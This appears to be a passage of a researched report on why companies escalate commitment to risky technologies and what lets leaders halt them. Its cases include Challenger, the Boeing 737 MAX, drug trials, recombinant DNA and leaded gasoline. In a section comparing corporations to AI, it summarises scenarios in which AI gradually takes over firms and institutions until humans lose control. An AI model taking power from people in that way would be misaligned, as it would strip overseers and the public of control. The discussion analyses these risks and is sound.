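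By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that synthetic gasoline couldn't compete. IG Farben, the group that BASF had joined, had already invested heavily in it. In December 1933 the company signed an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed it a price and a market. Hughes thought that momentum helped to explain why the company drew close to the regime. This is one historian's reading of one case and is hard to test, but it shows how a firm with an expensive technology may look for a new customer instead of closing the plant. Hughes also thought that a large enough shock from outside could break momentum.

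### Getting used to warning signs

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal. According to the design, the gas should never have damaged these rings, but engineers had found damage as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981.

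In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how engineers responded to damage in the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time they found damage, they studied it, calculated that the rings could survive more, and classed the risk as acceptable. The shuttle then came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgment. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. After a few years, people who had once expected no damage were treating quite a lot of it as routine.

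The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly when the joints were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far below that. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The engineers suspected that cold made the rings less effective but didn't have the data to prove it. By then, NASA in effect expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

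Vaughan argues that the managers weren't knowingly gambling with lives and mostly followed NASA's own procedures. The presidential commission that investigated the accident gave more weight to poor communication and an overambitious launch schedule. These accounts overlap, because Vaughan thinks years of schedule pressure had shaped what people at NASA considered normal. But not everybody had got used to the seal damage. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in July 1985 that the seals could cause a catastrophe.

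*The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) mentions a simpler case, in which a company continued with an aircraft brake that many of its people knew wouldn't work. At NASA, most of those involved seem to have believed that the shuttle was safe enough. Getting more information to senior people would have helped more at the brake company than at NASA, where they would also have had to interpret it differently.

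Competition explains little about the final decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle to launch satellites, but it would have gained almost nothing if NASA had waited a few days for warmer weather. NASA's managers launched anyway, though a short delay would have done little harm.

### When there is no other project

Drug companies repeatedly decide whether to continue with a product, and later trial results show how good those decisions were. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein used such results in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004) to study decisions about 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, and Phase II trials look for signs that it works.

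Young firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs won approval. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers of young firms were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, while managers with several could more easily drop a weak one.

The young firms dropped fewer drugs after Phase I, when they should have dropped more if their drugs had been worse to begin with. The pattern was also stronger among young firms with a lot of cash, whose managers didn't need to persuade investors to pay for the next trial. Pressure from investors may therefore help end a bad project, at least when the investors can see that it is bad.

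If the managers gave up the firm's only drug, they might have to close the firm and lose their jobs. A company that makes only AI models would face much the same risk if it halted development, while Google could halt AI development and still sell advertising.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX stayed in the air

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with new engines that would use about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been leaning toward replacing its 737, which dated from the 1960s, with an entirely new aircraft. In mid-2011 American Airlines, which for years had bought only from Boeing, told Boeing that it was about to place a very large order with Airbus. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were to be 737s with new engines, which Boeing hadn't yet formally decided to build. Its board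 approved that aircraft, the 737 MAX, in August.

The most detailed account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee. Boeing wanted the aircraft to be cheap to develop and cheap for airlines to adopt. Above all, it wanted existing 737 pilots to need no simulator training. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training was required.

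The new engines were larger and sat higher and farther forward on the wing, which could push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose back down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could keep forcing the nose down even when it wasn't too high.

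The House report describes several warnings from inside the company:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.
- In 2013 employees noted that if they presented MCAS as a new function, regulators might require more training. They agreed to describe it to outsiders as part of an older system.
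- In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked the head of the 737 program to shut down the production line for a time, because exhausted workers were making mistakes.

Pierson was asking for a pause. He later testified that when he told the program's head that the armed forces had stopped operations over smaller safety problems, the head replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation. He was worried about the factory rather than MCAS, and investigators still disagree about whether a manufacturing fault contributed to either of the crashes that followed.

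On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had made MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, repeatedly push the nose down. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because in 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of the pilots' manual. After the crash Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and began to rewrite the software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

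On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the FAA followed on 13 March. US airlines couldn't carry passengers on it again until after November 2020.

| Decision | What rivalry explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Put new engines on the old 737 | Airbus was winning over a major customer | Little; Airbus had made a similar choice safely |
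| Promise that pilots would need no simulator training | Retraining costs could have tipped airlines toward Airbus | Why Boeing kept the target after it made MCAS more powerful |
| Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Pressure to save time and avoid extra training, perhaps | Why a safety review accepted it when a second sensor was already on board |
| Keep flying after the first crash | Fear of losing orders to Airbus | Why managers and regulators trusted pilots to cope |

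Rivalry explains the choice of aircraft and the hurry quite well, but the dangerous design less well. Comparing two sensors, as the repaired version does, would have cost Boeing very little next to a lost order. The failures inside the company look more like Vaughan's account of NASA. People classed MCAS as a minor addition early on and didn't revisit that judgment when Boeing later made it more powerful. The engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing were also Boeing employees, and 39 percent of respondents to a 2016 company survey perceived undue pressure.

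The 132 days between the two MAX crashes are the best evidence on whether Boeing could have stopped. Boeing later survived about 20 months without US deliveries of the MAX, at a cost it put early in 2020 at more than $18 billion. Most airlines kept their orders through 2019, partly because Airbus had sold its own production years ahead. For the same reason, airlines couldn't quickly have switched to Airbus if Boeing had asked them to ground the MAX in November 2018. A grounding of a few months would have been expensive, but it wouldn't have ruined the company. Boeing's managers didn't know, though, that a second aircraft would crash so soon. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive, later told the Senate that Boeing would have decided differently if it had known then what it knew a year later.

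### Do firms stop more easily than this suggests?

Firms often end projects, so inertia and escalation don't keep every one alive. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market (Hay and colleagues, *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*, 2014). Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser, a fast airliner, in 2002 because airlines wanted cheaper flights more than faster ones.

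But most of these projects had failed on the company's own terms, because the product didn't work or nobody wanted it. A technology that endangers outsiders can still make its owner rich, which gives managers a reason to carry on even without bias or wounded pride. This limits what we can learn about AI from escalation research, which mostly concerns projects that were losing money or disappointing their owners.

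One proposed remedy is to give the decision to somebody new, as Charles Prince said banks do with bad loans. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed Californian banks for nine years and found that they set aside more money for problem loans, and wrote more of them off, after senior managers left. But a bank's troubles may have caused both the departures and the write-offs. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by looking at Indian banks whose chief executives left only because they had reached retirement age. The new chief executives still set aside more for bad loans and cut lending, and the banks' share prices fell.

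Replacing the person who made a decision doesn't always stop further investment in it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who hadn't made the original decision reinvested about as much as those who had, if they also preferred the chosen course. In *Vicarious entrapment*, newcomers who identified with their predecessor also kept investing in the predecessor's failing choice. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, found only conditional support in a real organisation for giving later decisions to different people. An AI company that replaced its chief executive with another enthusiast from the same laboratory might therefore change little.

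Boeing removed Muilenburg in December 2019 and, two weeks later, dropped its long resistance to simulator training for MAX pilots. That fits the theory, but regulators were pressing for the training anyway.

The other main remedy is to decide in advance what would make the firm stop. In an experiment reported in *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that one of the most effective techniques they compared was to set a minimum target and agree beforehand to change policy if the project missed it. Making a bad result less threatening to the person responsible also worked well, as did judging people by how they reached a decision rather than by its outcome.

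This evidence is fairly thin. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, part of a public record of repeated experiments, lists one failed attempt to reproduce the study. It tested the effect of holding people accountable, so it doesn't count against minimum targets, but it is a reason to be less sure of the study as a whole. Changing the decision-maker has slightly more support from real companies because of the evidence from banks, though FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a 2022 test of that remedy as having mixed results.

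NASA's experience suggests how a stopping rule can fail. In 1985, after hot gas burned through a seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches until engineers had dealt with the problem. The manager in charge of the boosters had the authority to waive the constraint, and he did so for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Each waiver probably seemed as reasonable as the one before.

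Pfizer did stop developing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million. An independent board was monitoring deaths in a trial of about 15,000 patients. In December 2006 the board reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the others, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended the whole program that weekend, two days after its chief executive had praised the drug to investors.

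Pfizer had less to gain by resisting than NASA's manager did, since regulators were very unlikely to approve a drug that seemed to kill people. But the people who counted the deaths also didn't work for Pfizer and had no launch date to meet. A firm that wants to follow its stopping rule should probably let outsiders judge when a project has broken it. AI companies that set their own thresholds for stopping have mostly kept that judgment for themselves.

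## Are corporations beyond the control of the people who run them?

Escalation and inertia make it hard for leaders to change a company's course. Some writers go further and argue that nobody really controls a large corporation, not even its chief executive. Economists and social critics argue that competition eliminates firms that don't put profit first, whatever their leaders want. Management scholars argue that big organisations spread each decision among so many people that nobody makes it. Some philosophers think a corporation is an agent in its own right, with judgments that its directors may not share.

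### Competition as an outside force

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), described English employers who worked adults and children to exhaustion. He thought this depended little on whether an employer was kind or cruel, because competition acted on each of them like a law imposed from outside. One of his examples was an 1863 petition in which 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, asked for a law to limit child labor. The firms said they deplored the evils of the trade but couldn't prevent them by agreement among themselves. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts in 1864. Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, made a similar point in 2007 about competition in Wall Street lending.

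But Marx also mentioned Robert Owen, who introduced a ten-hour day at his New Lanark cotton mills soon after 1810, decades before the law required it. The mills stayed profitable. Owen's partners disliked the cost of his reforms, so he bought them out in 1813 with the help of new investors. These investors, who included the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, agreed to limit their return to 5 percent a year. An employer with a profitable business and investors willing to accept a limited return could evidently treat workers much better than his rivals did.

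In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how competition could shape an industry even if no manager tried to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had gas stations. Before long, the only people still driving would be on that road, and they would look wise, though they had only been lucky. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every businessman says he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor will still have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the typical firm will end up using less labor.

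If Alchian is right, the good intentions of a few chief executives may not change what an industry looks like in the long run. But his condition for survival is fairly lenient. A firm has to make some profit, which is much less than the most it could make, and it has to do better only than the competitors it really has. He compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm that earns a comfortable profit can therefore spend some of it on caution. (A firm that loses money can survive too, as long as investors keep paying.)

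Alchian also noted that the market can select only from what firms try. Managers tend to copy whatever has visibly succeeded, partly because a failed experiment is harder to excuse than a failed imitation. So if every AI company races, that may be because a careful company couldn't survive, or because hardly anyone has tried to run one.

Selection also takes time. If two firms start with equal sales, and one grows by 20 percent a year while its more careful rival grows by 15 percent, the careful firm still has about 40 percent of their combined sales after ten years. In a faster market, where one firm doubles every year and the careful one grows by 50 percent, the careful firm's share falls to 19 percent in five years. But if both firms double every year, and one stops growing for three months before returning to its old rate, its share falls to about 46 percent and stays there. A single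 pause therefore reduces a firm's share only once, unless the lost share also slows its later growth, while a permanently lower growth rate keeps reducing it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs, gave a bleak version of the argument in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He argued that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value, those who give it up displace those who refuse. Eventually everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead. In one of his examples, rats on a crowded island stop making art because those that still spend time on it lose out to rats that only look for food.

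Alexander named four things that hold this process back: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need to satisfy customers and workers. A coffee plantation has to grow decent coffee and pay enough to attract workers. But if it finds a pesticide that raises its yield and makes customers sick without their knowing why, competition will push it to use the pesticide. This fits the evidence on emissions tests and hospitals.

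A reply on the blog Nintil objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that his conclusion changes if they are only 95 percent selfish. The conclusion also depends on how much the competitors have to spare. The rats have nothing to spare, so any rat that makes art dies. Alexander accepted that creatures with plenty of resources can do things that don't help them compete. A few large companies with billions of dollars have more freedom to do such things than the rats, although they have to compete for that money too.

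### Decisions that nobody seems to make

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside finance in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They concluded that managers controlled 44 percent of them, because no shareholder or group of shareholders owned enough to do so. This shows only that the owners had lost control, though it is sometimes cited as evidence that corporations are out of control. If Berle and Means were right, the managers had more freedom to give up profits than an owner-manager with partners to satisfy.

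The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The New Industrial State* (1967) that top managers don't control large firms either. He thought modern products need so many kinds of specialised knowledge that only groups of engineers, planners and salespeople, whom he called the technostructure, can make the important decisions. A chief executive can't easily check their recommendations and usually approves them. Galbraith thought that the technostructure mainly wanted security and growth, and that large firms' size had made them fairly safe from both shareholders and the market.

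Events in the 1980s contradicted that last part. Corporate raiders bought large companies, dismissed their managers and sold whole divisions, so outsiders could overrule the technostructure when it was profitable. Galbraith's point about knowledge has held up better, but it applies less to stopping a project than to building one. An executive who couldn't design an aircraft brake can still refuse to pay for one, but lacks confidence that refusing is right. Prince had the same difficulty with his traders' highly rated securities.

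The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988). He found that managers made their subordinates responsible for details and took credit for their successes. Chief executives set broad targets and left subordinates to work out how to meet them. One former executive told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". Ambitious managers tried to be promoted before their mistakes came to light. At a chemical company, executives put off repairs to coke ovens that would have cost a few million dollars, and the eventual bill was more than $100 million.

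If managers do what their superiors want, a chief executive who clearly wants a project stopped should find plenty of people willing to stop it. But the same people will have hidden bad news about the project from a chief executive who seemed to want it to succeed.

Dan Davies describes a more deliberate way of losing responsibility in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which he calls an accountability sink. It hands a decision to a rule, so that the people affected can't find anyone able to change it. In 1999 staff of the Dutch airline KLM killed 440 ground squirrels in a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following instructions, and the officials who wrote the rules never had to see the animals. An AI company could create an accountability sink by releasing any model that passes a fixed set of tests. If a model passed and then did great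 harm, the testers could say they had only run the tests, and the executives that they had only followed the policy.

However, people build accountability sinks and can take them apart. A company could require a named executive to sign each release and give that person the power to refuse. Jackall and Davies explain well why no one may ever decide what to do about a danger, but they don't show that a leader who insists on deciding will fail.

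### When a board disagrees with itself

The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a corporation can have intentions of its own. Every company has an organisation chart, rules for making decisions and policies, which turn what individuals do into something the company does for its own reasons. One of his examples was Gulf Oil's decision to join a cartel of uranium producers. The executives who voted for it may each have had private motives, but the company's reasons for joining were the ones that fit its policies.

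Christian List and Philip Pettit made this idea more precise in *Group Agency* (2011). They call an organisation a group agent when it has judgments and aims that nobody could work out by examining those of its members one by one. Their central example is the discursive dilemma. Suppose an AI company has three directors and a policy of continuing to develop a model only if both its safeguards are adequate and rivals would build something similar anyway.

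| | Are the safeguards adequate? | Would rivals build it anyway? | Should the company continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each director's views are consistent. Baker thinks stopping would work and Clark thinks the model isn't safe, so both want to stop. But if the board votes on each condition separately and then applies its policy, the company continues, even though two of its three directors think it should stop.

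The board could instead vote directly on whether to continue, and the company would stop. It would then officially hold that the safeguards are adequate, that rivals would build the model anyway, and that it continues when both are true, yet it would be stopping. Employees or a court could fairly ask why, and no explanation would have majority support on the board.

A different voting system wouldn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent opinions the directors might hold, treats the directors equally and handles every question in the same way. To stay consistent, a board must sometimes go against the majority on at least one question.

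If the three directors answered the first two questions independently, with even chances of yes and no, the conflict in the table would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 percent of the time. With a very large board, the figure would approach 25 percent. Real directors talk to each other and hear the same briefings, so these figures are not estimates for real companies.

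A board might not notice the conflict. It could approve the safeguards in March, accept a report on rivals in May and rely on a policy it had adopted a year earlier. The project would then continue without anyone asking the directors whether it should.

Still, the company in this example has little power over its directors. Baker and Clark are a majority, and once they share their views, they can change the policy or vote to stop. A group agent's judgments can differ from its members' only while the members keep following the procedure that produces the group's judgments. A board of three can quickly suspend that procedure, though it may last a long time in a company with thousands of employees and decades of accumulated policies.

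### Who answers for what the company did?

Suppose the company continues and the model causes a disaster. Baker and Clark can say they wanted to stop, and Adams can say that one vote out of three didn't decide the outcome. All three may have answered each question honestly and on reasonable evidence. If so, their individual blame may be too small to match the harm caused by the company's decision. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

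Pettit's earlier article, "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), opens with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in March 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain assumed he had closed them. Managers had turned down captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to identify one sufficiently senior person who was personally guilty.

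Pettit would hold the company responsible as well as any guilty individuals, since otherwise people could use companies to do harm that nobody has to answer for. The United Kingdom moved in this direction in 2007 with a law that lets courts convict an organisation of manslaughter because of how its senior managers ran it. But a fine mostly hurts shareholders, and because it comes after the harm, it would be of little use in a worldwide catastrophe. The gap in individual responsibility is also smaller than it seems if someone foresaw how the procedure might go wrong and left it in place. The people who rejected the warning light made a choice, even if no court could call it manslaughter.

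### Are corporations a slow form of AI?

The science fiction writer Charles Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He compares them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that destroys everything people care about in pursuit of its only goal, making paperclips. Companies have different goals, from brewing beer to launching rockets, but each must bring in money to survive. They replace their workers as a body replaces its cells, and can remove a chief executive who harms them. Stross thinks regulators are the main restraint on companies, but often act too slowly or come to serve the industry they are supposed to control.

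Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, makes a similar comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine never considered whether this was a good idea, then realised that corporations already behave this way. He believes that the people in charge could consider this, but that under capitalism they learn to let the market decide what is good.

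Chiang concludes that fears of superintelligent AI reveal more about Silicon Valley than about computers. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), also by Scott Alexander, replies that this is a strange use of the analogy. If corporations and a future AI would both pursue a goal while ignoring everything else people value, the dangers of corporations are no evidence that AI is safe. Alexander accepts part of the comparison. He says the people at Facebook know that offline friendships are valuable, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. That is a weaker claim than saying Facebook cannot act on it. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at its parent company, could give up some revenue to do so.

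In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses less on single companies than on processes that continue in much the same way whoever carries out each part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch comments on the idea, explains that we may learn more about the outcome from the structure of a market than from the behavior of particular firms. In one of Critch's stories, companies gradually hand their management to AI because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mainly with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to live, though no one in the story wants this. But a company can be efficient and still spend its profits as its owners wish, so Critch needs a further reason why owners would lose control of efficient companies.

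*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less power to change them. This could happen gradually, without any AI trying to seize power.

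Their argument also suggests where the comparison between corporations and AI fails today. A corporation still acts through people, who can refuse, resign, leak documents or vote. In 2023, OpenAI's staff forced its board to back down within five days. A paperclip maximizer has nobody inside it who could object to its goal, and it can't change that goal. Companies sometimes do change theirs, and Stross concedes that they also serve the wishes of whoever is "in the driver's seat". If AI does more of a company's work, fewer employees will be able to refuse, and the comparison will become more accurate.

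### Does it matter who the chief executive is?

If corporations were beyond anyone's control, replacing the person at the top would change little. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tested this in "Managing with Style" (2003) by following several hundred top managers who had worked for at least two large American companies. Many of the managers' habits came with them to the new firm. Some managers tended to buy other companies wherever they went, while others borrowed more or cut costs harder. Managers with business degrees were more aggressive on average, and older generations were more cautious. But the managers' identities explained only a modest part of the differences in what firms did, and most of the differences came from the firms themselves.

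Another explanation is that the board causes the change, since a board that has already decided to cut costs may hire a manager known for cutting them. In "Managers with and without Style" (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce looked at companies whose chief executives had left for reasons the board didn't choose, such as death or ill health. They found that these companies' policies changed no more than usual afterwards. They also questioned the statistical test behind Bertrand and Schoar's results.

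Illness offers another way to separate an executive's influence from the company's, because it removes the executive for a while without changing who has the job. In "Do CEOs Matter?" (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records and found that companies' profits and investment fell when their chief executives were in hospital. The effect was larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and businesses that depended on skilled staff. There was no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital. Most of the firms were small, so this is better evidence about start-ups than about large companies such as Citigroup.

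Investors behave as if chief executives matter. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell examined 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009, and found that share-price reactions, up or down, became much larger over that period. But these reactions measure what shareholders believed, and shareholders may have been overrating famous executives.

These researchers are partly answering different questions. A company can earn less while its leader is in hospital even if any competent successor would have adopted the same policies. None of the researchers studied executives who tried to abandon a profitable technology, and an ordinary successor probably wouldn't try. So most replacements may change little because boards choose similar people, not because a very different person would fail to change the company.

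### Somebody still chose

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), landowners' agents who come to evict tenant farmers say that the bank, which they call a monster, is making them do it. When a tenant objects that the bank is only made of men, the agents reply that every man in the bank hates what it does, and that "men made it, but they can't control it."

The moral objection to theories of corporate autonomy is that they excuse people who had a choice, and that executives who believe the excuse may stop looking for alternatives. Marx was unusually willing to excuse individuals, writing in the preface to *Capital* that he, less than anyone, could hold them responsible for social relations that had made them what they were. Alexander likewise wrote that nobody in a sufficiently cutthroat industry has any choice about business practices.

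But a theory can explain what usually happens without excusing any particular person. Alchian's argument is about which firms survive, and the travelers who ran out of gas had still been free to take their road. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed the excuse that someone else will do the job anyway. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, even when refusing won't improve the result.

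The reply is that George's refusal to take the job doesn't help anyone the weapons kill. If only total harm matters, he should take the job and work slowly. Both sides agree, however, that the decision is George's. An AI executive who stays in the race to influence it is in the same position, and it is fair to ask what influence they have had.

### The decisions leaders still control

A leader's freedom depends mostly on how long the sacrifice lasts and how much the firm can spare. A company with healthy profits or patient investors can delay a model, refuse to release one or pause for some months, and competition would take far longer than that to eliminate it. A permanent cost that its rivals avoid is harder to bear, especially in a market that doubles every year. Halting its only business could ruin even a company like this.

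Leaders usually have the most freedom before a project begins. They can set the rules for approving or stopping it while few people's jobs depend on the decision. Later they may have to overrule their own procedures as well as their staff.

The people who run a corporation can also ask for a law that binds everyone, which takes little sacrifice even in a fiercely competitive industry. The Staffordshire potters asked for such a law while they were still employing children.

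## Which industries have held back a risky technology, and what made it possible?

Scientists and companies have held back risky technologies several times in the past century, nearly always when they had little income to lose. Biologists paused some kinds of genetic experiment in 1974. Companies have stopped selling, or promised never to sell, leaded gasoline, a refrigerant, sterile seeds, a stain repellent and facial recognition for the police. Leaded gasoline was back on sale within about a year, but production of the refrigerant has almost ended worldwide.

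### Genetic engineering before it was an industry

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

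In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether these experiments were dangerous. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and were giving up their own lead by asking for the delay. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

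The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, made a version of these rules a condition of its grants in June 1976.

Companies didn't need those grants, so the rules didn't bind them. They generally said they would follow the rules anyway, including Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two months earlier. Companies had good reason to comply, because Congress was considering bills to regulate private laboratories, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied the rules to every laboratory within its limits.

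The NIH's rules didn't slow Genentech much in its race against two university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, and the rules were much looser for synthetic DNA than for DNA copied from human cells. A Harvard team that worked with the natural gene had to take its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England. Genentech won in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly began selling the insulin in 1982. By then the NIH had relaxed most of the rules, because the harms that people feared hadn't appeared.

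The biologists held back even though they were competing with each other for discoveries. But almost none of them had sales to lose, and a delay hurts a scientist less when every rival accepts it too. Berg doubted that an industry could do the same. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, he argued that scientists in public institutions should agree on rules early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field it is too late.

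### Seeds that Monsanto didn't yet own

Monsanto also gave up a technology before earning anything from it. In March 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and the cottonseed company Delta & Pine Land received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers would have had to buy new seed every year instead of saving some from the harvest. That spring, Monsanto, which sold genetically modified seeds, announced that it planned to merge with Delta & Pine Land.

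Opponents called the technology "Terminator". They worried mainly about poor farmers who couldn't afford new seed each year. *Terminator Terminated?* (1999), by ETC Group, which helped lead the protests, describes 18 months of opposition around the world. In June 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, urged Monsanto's board to abandon the idea. His criticism was hard to dismiss because his foundation had put more than $100 million into public research on genetically modified crops, according to IATP, a farm policy institute.

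In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised that the company would not commercialise sterile seeds. Monsanto was giving up little. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, Shapiro (1999) wrote that the company didn't yet own any such technology, that the version it hoped to acquire was at least five years from the market, and that it might never work. He also kept open the option of seeds that would grow normally but lose the trait Monsanto had added. In the meantime Monsanto could rely on patents and on contracts that forbade farmers to save its seed.

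Monsanto, however, had a large business to protect. The Western Producer's *No terminator gene* reported that analysts thought the pledge wise because Monsanto's existing modified seeds faced fierce opposition in Europe and elsewhere. The company gave up a speculative product that was making its main products harder to sell.

The merger fell through in December 1999, but Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land in 2007 and so acquired the technology it had promised not to sell. Campaigners had already questioned its sincerity in 2003, when they complained that a Monsanto employee had helped write an industry paper in favor of sterile seeds, according to GMWatch. Yet neither Monsanto nor any rival ever sold sterile seeds. In 2000 the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention had recommended against approving even field trials, so a rival would have had trouble finding somewhere to sell them.

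### The year without leaded gasoline

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to gasoline stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died of lead poisoning. Others died at DuPont and General Motors factories.

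New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline. Some scientists were more worried about the public than about the workers. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead from car exhausts would poison people so slowly that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed.

Ethyl suspended sales of leaded gasoline in May 1925, just before the US Surgeon General held a conference on it. He appointed a committee of experts, who examined about 250 drivers and garage workers. The committee reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further government studies. Sales resumed that year. The government did no serious studies of its own for decades, and industry-funded research dominated the field until the 1960s. American drivers could buy leaded gasoline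 for their cars until the end of 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

For about a year, Ethyl stopped selling its lead additive for gasoline, which was almost its only product. Its owners, two of the richest companies in America, could easily cover its losses, and its patents kept rivals from selling leaded gasoline in the meantime. Drivers could still use fuel blended with alcohol or benzene, which also reduced knocking. The pause would have put Ethyl at much greater risk if those blends had taken over the market.

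Ethyl's pause had a condition for resuming, and people outside the company decided whether Ethyl had met it. This arrangement is usually a good safeguard, as Pfizer's decision to drop torcetrapib shows. It failed here because a study of a few hundred people over some months could detect severe poisoning but not the slow damage Henderson was worried about.

### How DuPont came to support a ban

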